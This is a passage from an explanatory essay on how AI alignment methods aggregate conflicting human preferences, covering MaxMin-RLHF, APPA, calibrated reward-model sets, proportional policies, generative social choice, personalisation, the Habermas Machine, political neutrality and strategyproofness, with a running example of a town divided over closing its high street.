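Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. Suppose each resident's preferred response is worth 1 to them and the other is worth 0. If the chatbot writes A with probability $p$, the seven get $p$ on average and the three get $1-p$. The smaller of these two values is largest at $p = 0.5$. The answer would be the same for a split of 99 to 1, because group size does not appear in the formula. If the chatbot could also write a compromise worth 0.6 to both groups, it would write that every time.

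As with Bakker and colleagues' group statements, looking for the lowest score only makes sense if scores are comparable between groups, and training does not ensure that they are. If both scores for the three residents were 1 point higher, the three would always seem at least as well off as the seven, so the chatbot would write A every time.

Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play 60 raters from two groups with opposed tastes. As the ratio between the groups went from 1:1 to 10:1, a single reward model's accuracy for the smaller group fell from 70% to 42%, below chance. They then trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model, for three such pairs of groups. By the second group's standards, models trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the starting model in 56% to 60% of comparisons, and models trained on a single reward from a 10:1 mixture won 45% to 46%. But the MaxMin reward models were trained on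 evenly mixed raters, and models trained on a single reward from an even mixture won 52% to 54%. The comparisons used 50 test prompts and GPT-4 as the judge, so some of the remaining gap could be chance.

A smaller test shows that MaxMin-RLHF works best when raters' preferences are compatible. Most simulated raters wanted film reviews to be positive, and a minority wanted them short. Training with one reward model led to long, positive reviews, whereas MaxMin-RLHF led to short, positive ones. A review can be both short and positive, so both groups got what they wanted, but residents who disagree about closing a street can't all be satisfied.

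*MaxMin-RLHF* also makes training harder. *MPO* (2025) points to unstable training when objectives compete, and to the compute needed for several reward models and repeated reinforcement learning. It proposes a way to combine preferences that uses less compute.

### Adjusting the weights during training

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, avoid attending only to the worst-off group. Each group keeps its preference data to itself and sends back scores for the responses that the language model writes. The system tracks a running average $h_g$ of group $g$'s scores, which lie between 0 and 1, and gives lagging groups more weight:

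$$\alpha_g = \frac{\exp\big((1-h_g)/0.1\big)}{\sum_{g'}\exp\big((1-h_{g'})/0.1\big)}, \qquad \text{reward} = \log\Big(\frac1N\sum_g \exp(\alpha_g r_g)\Big)$$

$N$ is the number of groups and $r_g$ is group $g$'s score for the response. When the groups' scores are nearly equal, the system uses a plain average.

If the chatbot wrote A 70% of the time, the running averages would be 0.7 for the seven and 0.3 for the three. The three would then get 98% of the weight, and training would push the chatbot towards B until the averages were equal. The chatbot should end up writing A and B about equally often, as with MaxMin-RLHF, because both groups again count equally, whatever their size.

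Srewa and colleagues tested this on survey questions with three small models. The models had to rank the possible answers, and the researchers scored how well that one ranking matched each group's. The table gives the score of the worst-served group, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Groups and model | Average of all groups | Worst-off group only | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
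| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| US demographic groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| US demographic groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
| US demographic groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.210 | 0.237 | 0.230 |

APPA's reported improvement of "up to 28%" over averaging comes from the Gemma model on the ranking task for countries. Before this training, Gemma's lowest score for any country was 0.434. APPA raised that lowest score by 6%, while averaging reduced it. On a different task, estimating what share of people in each country would pick each answer, Gemma's lowest score was only 4% higher with APPA than with averaging (0.843 compared with 0.812).

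The researchers also computed a fairness index, which is 1 when all groups score the same. For Gemma's country rankings, it was 0.854 with averaging, 0.873 with the worst-off rule and 0.891 with APPA. These gains are modest and come from multiple-choice questions. Another model predicted the group opinions used as targets. Srewa and colleagues leave longer writing to future work.

### Reward models that vote like the group

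A developer who thinks seven people should count for more than three needs a method that accounts for how many people hold each preference. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a small set of reward models and weighting them so that, for any two responses, the total weight of the models preferring one response matches the share of raters who prefer it. For the high street, one reward model with weight 0.7 would prefer A and another with weight 0.3 would prefer B. The developer would then train a separate policy with each reward model.

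If $\hat p$ is the weighted share of reward models that prefer one response and $p^*$ is the share of raters who do, the set is $\varepsilon$-calibrated when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

on average over prompts and pairs of responses. The number of reward models required grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however large the population is. To see why, imagine copying the preferences of $k$ randomly drawn raters. The expected squared error of their vote is $p^*(1-p^*)/k$, which is never more than $1/(4k)$. With 25 reward models, the typical error is therefore at most 10 percentage points.

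A set like this can represent votes that no single reward model can. In the earlier cycle of three equal blocs, for example, one reward model per bloc would reproduce every two-to-one majority. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt with known votes, so Halpern and colleagues build an approximate set one model at a time, training each new model on the error left by the earlier ones.

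On four datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the votes better than any single reward model that always picks the majority's choice. That benchmark is easy to beat on contested pairs. On a 70–30 pair, such a model has a squared error of 0.09, while an ordinary reward model could predict the 70% exactly. The comparison makes more sense for the finished chatbot, since strong optimisation depends on the order of the scores, not on the 70%. In one of the datasets, the raters were models, and no people judged the resulting policies.

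A set of reward models can match the votes without recovering the real groups. The two towns from earlier produced identical votes, although one was divided over the street and the other over detail, so a set calibrated for one town is equally well calibrated for the other.

Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove reward models with extreme views with a limited loss of calibration, but a model that represents a minority can look extreme. If every question split residents 70–30, a reward model that always sided with the seven residents in the majority would disagree with a random resident 30% of the time, and one that always sided with the other three would disagree 70% of the time. For a perfectly calibrated set, the theorem's strictest cutoff flags any reward model that disagrees more than twice as often as the best one, so it would remove the three residents' model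 entirely.

The developer still has to decide how to use the policies. The chatbot could pick one at random for each request, which produces the 70–30 mix. It could also show responses from all of them, combine those responses into one, or let users choose a policy. Letting users choose would give all ten residents the response they prefer. Halpern and colleagues consider a short menu of policies safer than a model tailored to each person, which might reinforce that person's biases.

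### Influence in proportion to size

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, get a proportional mix from one policy, without grouping raters or knowing who cast which vote. For each response $y_i$, they find its worst result in a head-to-head vote and make its probability proportional to that:

$$u_i = \min_{y \neq y_i} P(y_i \succ y), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

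The share of people who rank $y_i$ first is at most $u_i$, because those people would choose it in every comparison. This limit is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so the chatbot writes A 70% of the time. A chatbot trained with ordinary RLHF or Nash learning would always write A if nothing kept its policy near the starting point.

With more responses, the result may not be exactly proportional. Suppose the chatbot also writes C, a compromise, and the seven rank the responses A, C, B while the three rank them B, C, A. The limits are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for each of the others, which gives A 54% and B and C 23% each. C gets as much as B, although nobody ranks it first, because the same head-to-head votes could come from a town where three people rank C first and nobody ranks B first. The method must give both towns the same split, and in each town every bloc gets at least 77% of its proportional share.

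The rule also limits what a bloc can gain by misreporting its preferences. A bloc with a share $w$ of the population can never push its favourite above $(1+w)/2$, which is 65% for the three residents. If A and B are the only options, the three residents can't push their favourite above 30%.

No rule can both guarantee every bloc some influence and always choose a response that wins every head-to-head vote. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that moves the policy gradually from proportional shares to the majority's choice. They tested this tradeoff on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. RLHF's choice beat a random film 78% of the time, but some blocs got none of the probability. The proportional policy beat a random film 60% of the time and gave every bloc at least 49% of its proportional share.

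The results were weaker in an experiment that trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B. On questions of style, the worst-served group got 50% of its share, compared with 38% under DPO, but on questions of expertise it got 14%, compared with 13% under DPO. Using GPT-4.1 to supply the preferences and classify the responses added noise to both steps.

### A list of statements

Mixing shows both sides over many requests, but someone who asks only once still sees one side. The method in *Generative Social Choice*, by Fish, Gölz and colleagues, instead returns a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the population. If seven of ten residents support A and three support B, each statement in a list of five would represent two people. Three statements would represent supporters of A, one would represent supporters of B, and one would have to cover the remaining person from each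 side.

The method uses a language model to predict how well a statement captures a person's view and to write a statement that a given number of people would rate highly. To choose $k$ statements for $n$ people, the system looks for the statement that its $n/k$ strongest supporters would value most, assigns it to them, and repeats the process with the remaining people.

If the language model did both tasks perfectly, the list would satisfy balanced justified representation. This condition requires that in any group of at least $n/k$ people who would all rate the same statement at 8 out of 10 or higher, at least one member gets a statement they rate that highly. The list would meet it because, when the first member of the group receives a statement, the whole group is still waiting, so a statement that at least $n/k$ people rate 8 or higher is available. The system chooses one at least as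 good, so that member gets at least an 8. The other members could still be unhappy with their statements.

In a trial on abortion policy, the researchers collected opinions from 100 US residents and condensed them into five statements. They matched a new sample of 100 people to the statements, 20 to each. Of these, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. Unlike in most of the experiments above, the researchers asked people whether the output represented their views.

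A list can still mislead if it gives a large group and a small one the same space. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia limit the total number of words and divide them in proportion to support. In a 100-word summary for the high street, supporters of A would get about 70 words and supporters of B about 30. Their guarantee of proportionality allows for errors by the language model and weakens gradually as the errors grow. The system did better than four alternatives on both satisfaction and proportionality, in tests on drug reviews and a discussion of city improvements.

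### The case for personal preferences

Of these methods, only a menu uses information about the person asking. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that models should use this information because a reward averaged over everyone may not describe any real user. For example, an expert wants technical detail and a beginner wants plain explanations, so a response pitched between them may suit neither. On this view, giving each person a suitable response would help minorities without making the majority worse off. In the college example, a chatbot that knew students' family incomes could mention the grant only to those who need it.

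Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised language tasks. A developer does not need a full model for each user. Small sets of extra parameters can adapt a shared model, and one system serves thousands of these sets from a single graphics processor. A chatbot can also personalise its replies by reading a user's earlier conversations or stated preferences.

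A personalised reward model still has to learn what each person wants from very little data. Suppose 30% of a town's residents prefer response B, and residents choose the response they really prefer three times out of four. A new user who picks B once has only a 56% chance of being one of the people who prefer it, rising to 79% after two such choices and 92% after three. Preferences about other subjects need more questions, and people's wishes change with the task and their mood. Until the system has learned enough about someone, its best guess comes from the group's preferences, so personalisation reduces the need to aggregate them but doesn't remove it.

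### What personalisation cannot settle

A chatbot that learns what someone likes to hear may keep saying it. Gârbacea accepts that this could trap users in filter bubbles, where they see little that challenges them, and entrench their values by making other views easy to ignore. Learning a user's preferences also gives the system a detailed profile, which someone could use to manipulate the user and which can reveal political opinions or health conditions the user never mentioned.

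Gârbacea replies that aggregation has its own effect on opinion. In one study the paper cites, extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. Gârbacea proposes personalising within limits, letting users inspect and correct their profiles, and making sure they still see a range of views. Gârbacea also calls making everyone use a model built for the majority a form of manipulation. That comparison seems strained, because a uniform chatbot may push everyone in the same direction but cannot select the argument most likely to persuade a particular person.

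The limits of personalisation depend on who is affected. Gârbacea would let tone, length and technical level vary freely, because they mainly affect the user. Political and other sensitive topics would need safeguards, and the rules on factual accuracy, safety and harm to third parties would be the same for everyone. The claim that personalisation makes nobody worse off is therefore plausible for the length of an answer, but not for instructions that help a user harm someone else.

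On the high street question, a chatbot can give a recommendation to the seven residents who want one and both sides of the argument to the other three. But the town has only one high street, so if the council asks for a plan, the residents can't each have their own. The limits on personalisation also apply to everyone. Gârbacea would set them through open deliberation that people can contest, so a divided public would have to agree on how far its chatbots may differ. If it couldn't agree, it would need some rule for combining its preferences.

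## Can such a response stand in for a group's decision?

A council whose residents can't agree on a rule might simply ask a chatbot what they would choose. Suppose seven of the ten residents want the high street closed to cars and three want it kept open. The chatbot replies, "The people of this town want to close the high street." The council could treat that reply as a prediction, as a text the residents endorse, or as their decision, and each use needs different evidence:

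| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Prediction: the residents would choose this | Real votes or assemblies on the same question, held without the system and compared with its answer |
| Endorsement: the residents agree with it when they read it | Ratings from the residents themselves, including the losing side, with real alternatives to compare |
| Authority: the town should act on it because the residents decided it | Facts about the procedure, such as who could take part, who chose the question and whether the residents could reject the answer |

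Predicting a group's decision is different from having the authority to make it. A pollster who called every election correctly still couldn't appoint a mayor. Individual approval is also different from a group decision. A resident can endorse a rule that the council imposed without asking anyone, and the three residents who lose a vote may dislike the result but accept that the town has decided.

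The experiments so far mostly concern prediction and endorsement. The test of digital representatives used models to judge the outcome, so it only provides evidence about prediction. The people who approved of their machine-written statements on abortion policy were endorsing them. DeepMind's investment game came closest to a real decision, because the players' vote determined the rule for a final round that paid money.

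A prediction also has to specify when and how the group would choose. For example, support for reducing the prison population rose during the UK citizens' assembly, so an accurate prediction of opinion before the assembly would have been wrong afterwards.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that even accurate predictions should not replace formal democratic decisions, because some parts of democracy are valuable apart from the results they produce. A resident whose model votes for them loses the chance to take part, even if it votes as they would have. Lazar and Manuali see more promise in informal public life, where language models could help people find information, organise and hold leaders to account.

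### Objections to the Habermas Machine

DeepMind presented the Habermas Machine as a possible aid to citizens' assemblies. Palomo Hernández objects that it replaces the exchange of reasons with a search for approval. For each question, members write twice and rank statements twice, always alone. They never have to justify an opinion to someone who disagrees. The system takes their preferences as given and looks for a text that satisfies them, whereas deliberation should also let people ask what their preferences ought to be.

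Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, points out in *Computation and Deliberation*, a post for the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, that the DeepMind study measured agreement and endorsement but not whether members came to trust or respect one another. Its results therefore don't show whether people came to understand their opponents or merely accepted a tactful sentence. Sætra also worries that participants will examine a statement less critically if they think a machine is neutral.

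The designers credit the mediation with bringing members' opinions closer together. Palomo Hernández thinks the machine imposed an agreement that it had calculated people would accept. The experiments can't settle this because none of them had a group discuss the question directly. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes a framework for assessing how democratic an AI system is, takes a middle position. It credits the critique round with pushing people beyond their first reactions, but calls the process "a very controlled form of deliberation".

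Palomo Hernández's other main objection is that the design contains a theory of democracy that its designers treat as neutral. They judge the machine by its efficiency, fairness and ability to scale. It is efficient partly because it leaves out stages of deliberation. It is fair in that it gives everyone's preferences equal weight. It scales by adding more individuals, with no role for the organisations that usually connect citizens to politics.

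The designers also controlled the agenda. A language model wrote the discussion questions from examples they supplied, and they removed any questions they thought likely to provoke extreme or offensive comments. One example was whether to "further increase" corporate taxes, which may suggest that taxes have already risen a lot. Palomo Hernández concedes that a group could choose its own questions for the machine, so this criticism applies more to the experiments than to the machine.

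The emphasis on agreement is harder to remove. Every discussion ends in a group statement, so a group can't finish by concluding that its members' positions are irreconcilable. According to Palomo Hernández, this misreads Habermas, who asks people to be open to agreement but does not expect them to reach it, and who thinks any outcome should remain open to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar argument by Volpe. It finds a common theme among the critics: people must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents them. (Palomo Hernández worked from DeepMind's publications and did not observe the machine in use.)

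### The designers' replies

Some of the machine's designers address objections like these in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay for the Knight Institute at Columbia University. They defend keeping members apart by arguing that people may speak more honestly when nobody can judge them. They accept that this sacrifices some of the trust and empathy that can develop face to face, and say it is an open question whether a good proposal depends on that trust and empathy. In surveys after the experiments, participants felt most of the time that they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These answers give some reassurance about coercion but don't show what participants thought of their opponents.

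The designers also point out that meetings exclude most of the people a decision affects. The essay suggests including them by dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

If every stage followed a majority of six out of ten, a view could win with only 216 supporters out of 1,000, with six at each of six tables in each of six clusters. Assigning residents to tables at random would make this extreme case very unlikely, but the final statement could still differ from what the residents would choose in a single vote.

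The designers reply that common ground can be modest. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would prepare the group for a vote. They describe the machine's output as a proposal that people can criticise or reject, and say it is not meant to produce binding policy by itself. This would answer much of the objection, but the experiments tested statements of shared opinion, so they don't show how well the machine would describe a disagreement.

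The essay also proposes showing members how the reward model expects them to rank the statements, so that they can correct it. This would give the machine a better claim to represent them. The designers still don't claim that its statements have authority, so their view on that point is close to Lazar and Manuali's.

### When a majority's text looks unanimous

If a group's statement begins "We believe", readers outside the group can't tell whether everyone agreed or a narrow majority did. The simulated election doesn't require unanimity, so a statement can win by beating every rival six votes to four.

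On divisive questions, only about two in five statements from the machine's 2022 predecessor had the agreement of everyone in the group. If a council had published all the statements as unanimous, most would have misrepresented at least one member. Combining statements in stages makes this worse, because each table passes on a single text whether it agreed completely or split six to four.

The obvious remedy is for the council to publish the split and the main objection with the statement, for example, "Seven of ten residents support closing the high street. Three oppose it, mainly because shops need deliveries." Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* recommends similar standards for governments that use AI to summarise public comments: a summary should be faithful to what people said, preserve their disagreements, be traceable to the evidence, be open to challenge by the people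 it represents, and connect clearly to a decision.

### Equal approval from each side

A chatbot could also aim for a response that both sides accept equally. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes this standard, called maximum equal approval, for answers about controversial topics. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides.

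Suppose a town has 70 supporters of closing the high street and 30 opponents, and that they would approve of three possible responses at these rates:

| Response | Supporters | Opponents | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends closing the street | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| Gives the best arguments for each side | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Says only that the issue is complicated | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The recommendation wins if the measure is approval across the whole town, although nine out of ten opponents reject it. A standard that looks for equal approval from both sides favours the response that argues both sides. Both sides approve of the vague response equally too, but it fails the other half of that standard because a different response could make both sides happier.

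In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) write this as

$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \; \big|s_1(y) - s_2(y)\big|$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two sides' approval scores for response $y$. The set $\mathcal{P}$, called the Pareto frontier, contains the responses for which no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The vague response is outside this set.

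The formula does not include the sizes of the two sides. If supporters made up less than 62.5% of the town, approval by the whole town would also favour the balanced response. Equal approval would favour it even if they made up 99%. Equal approval therefore protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also gives a handful of people as much influence as everyone else combined. Stray and colleagues note that a developer could instead aim for approval in proportion to each side's size.

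They tested the standard with 7,434 people in the US and 20 disputed policy questions. They took 200 prompts from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and had five AI models answer them normally. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer from each side's perspective and a balanced answer with a paragraph for each side. Participants rated their approval on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 1:

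| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT's normal answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's normal answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Both sides approved of Grok's normal answers about equally but preferred the balanced ones, so the normal answers resemble the vague response about the high street. The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. A score of 0.68 means that the typical reaction was mild approval, not that 68% of people approved, because "agree" counts as 0.75 and a neutral rating as 0.5.

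On average, a balanced answer lowered each side's approval by less than 0.10 compared with an answer that argued that side's case. The drop was larger among conservatives on abortion (0.26) and among liberals on moving money away from the police (0.14). Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who objected to hearing the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

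Equal approval also depends on how a developer defines the sides. The study divided people by their position on each issue, because those positions often did not follow a general liberal-conservative split. Dividing the town into drivers and cyclists could lead to a different "neutral" response than dividing it into supporters and opponents of closure. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that true neutrality is neither feasible nor always desirable, and that developers can only approximate it.

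Even a perfectly balanced answer would leave the council with a decision to make. Residents who approve of the answer are endorsing its description of their dispute, but they still disagree about what to do with the street.

### How a rater can gain by exaggerating

If real decisions depend on the answers, people have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the Borda example, six of the ten residents rank the responses A, B, C and four rank them B, C, A, so B wins with 14 points to A's 12. If three of A's supporters falsely rank B last, B drops to 11 points and A wins. An ordinary reward model would learn the false ranking too. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that raters become strategic once they understand such a rule.

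When a system adds up estimates of how strongly people feel, one person may be enough to change the result. The following example adapts a proof from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025). Suppose one resident cares only about vehicle access and another only about clean air. Plan P scores 0.5 on both, while Plan Q scores 0.75 on access and 0 on clean air.

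| | Plan P | Plan Q |
|---|---|---|
| True value to the first resident | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to the second resident | 0.5 | 0 |
| True total | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value the first resident reports | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total the system sees | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both residents answer honestly, the system picks P. But the first resident can pretend to dislike clean air as much as they like access, by choosing dirtier plans whenever asked to compare plans. P then appears to have no value to that resident, so the system picks Q. The first resident gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

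Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this kind of misreporting succeeds against both MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises total value. They also construct a case in which one dishonest rater reduces the total value almost to zero by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. The rater does this because the response they want has a lot of that feature.

### What honesty costs

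A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ raters and no further assumptions, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as $1/k$ of the best possible value.

Suppose each of ten residents has a different favourite plan, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. All ten also value the same compromise at 0.99, for a total of 9.9. A theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that, when there are at least three options, a strategyproof voting rule must always follow one particular voter, choose between two options fixed in advance, or draw one of these rules by lottery. Following one resident gives a total of about 1, and a rule restricted to two options will usually miss the compromise if there are many plans.

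To do better, the researchers assume that the chatbot can adjust every feature of its responses independently. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature, then uses the median weight, which resists exaggeration as the median of ratings does. It also allows for errors in the estimates by choosing the policy that does best under pessimistic assumptions.

Those errors still leave some room for manipulation, but the possible gain shrinks as raters label more comparisons. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the gain is at most proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, apart from terms that depend on how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. Quadrupling the comparisons halves this limit. The guarantee on total value requires more comparisons, because one part of the possible shortfall grows with $k\sqrt{d/n}$, where $k$ is the number of raters. A developer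 with ten times as many raters would need a hundred times as many comparisons from each to keep that part constant.

The assumption about features also rules out the example of P and Q, where the town can improve access only by accepting dirtier air. The median can still overlook a minority with strong preferences, no matter how many residents take part.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact guarantee of strategyproofness in a simpler setting, where the model chooses between two responses to each question. Its method counts only which response each person would choose, so people gain nothing by exaggerating. Another strategyproof method is to pick one rater at random and follow that person's preferences. Raters have no reason to lie, because their answers matter only if they are picked. Neither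 method can find a compromise by weighing how strongly people feel.

Developers could also reward honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting raters' influence over repeated rounds instead of paying them for truthful answers. Truthful answers are hard to recognise in a divided group. If a platform treated disagreement with other raters as a sign of dishonesty, it would reduce the influence of raters who sincerely hold minority views.

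How much manipulation to expect depends on what raters have at stake. A contractor judging poems probably has little reason to lie, but a shop owner judging plans for the high street has one. The Habermas Machine's designers acknowledge in their essay that it assumes people are sincere, and that participants might learn to manipulate it with practice. Its critique round may make this possible, since minorities gained influence there and members could try to do the same by overstating their objections. The experiments had no real policy at stake, so they offer little evidence about how often people would try to manipulate the process.

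### Who is "the public"?

A company that trains a chatbot on public feedback has to decide whose feedback counts as public. Dai (2026) discusses this choice in *Who is the public?*, written after a workshop at the University of California, Berkeley, on using public feedback to evaluate AI systems. The choice affects which problems seem important and how people judge them.

One candidate is a system's users. Their conversations and Reddit posts show how they use it in everyday life, but Dai points out that a conversation doesn't reveal why someone asked or what happened afterwards. Users also differ from the general public. Dai cites polling in which AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A developer who surveyed only users could wrongly conclude that Americans in general are positive about AI.

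Participants in studies and polls are another candidate. Researchers can ask them exactly what they want to know, but in a less natural setting. Academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and the workshop's participants weren't sure how this affects who signs up. Stray and colleagues recruited through Prolific, the platform that Dai describes as standard, so the same uncertainty applies to their approval scores. Dai thinks polls are still useful for rough judgments, but would not read much into more than one significant figure. By that standard, the gap between 0.60 and 0.72 for GPT's normal answers is suggestive, but the gap between 0.68 and 0.69 is not meaningful.

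The last candidate is anyone who wants to report an experience without being recruited by a researcher. Their reports could reveal problems that no survey had asked about. However, people with strong feelings or spare time would probably report more, and an organised campaign could flood the system with reports.

For the high street, these definitions would produce three publics: residents who use the chatbot, residents who answer a survey, and anyone who writes in. A delivery driver from the next town might appear only in the third, although closing the street would change their working day. The town has an electoral register, and voters can replace the council. A chatbot used in many countries has no such register, so its developer chooses the population. Sortition can select a panel that matches that population, but can't show that the developer chose the right population.
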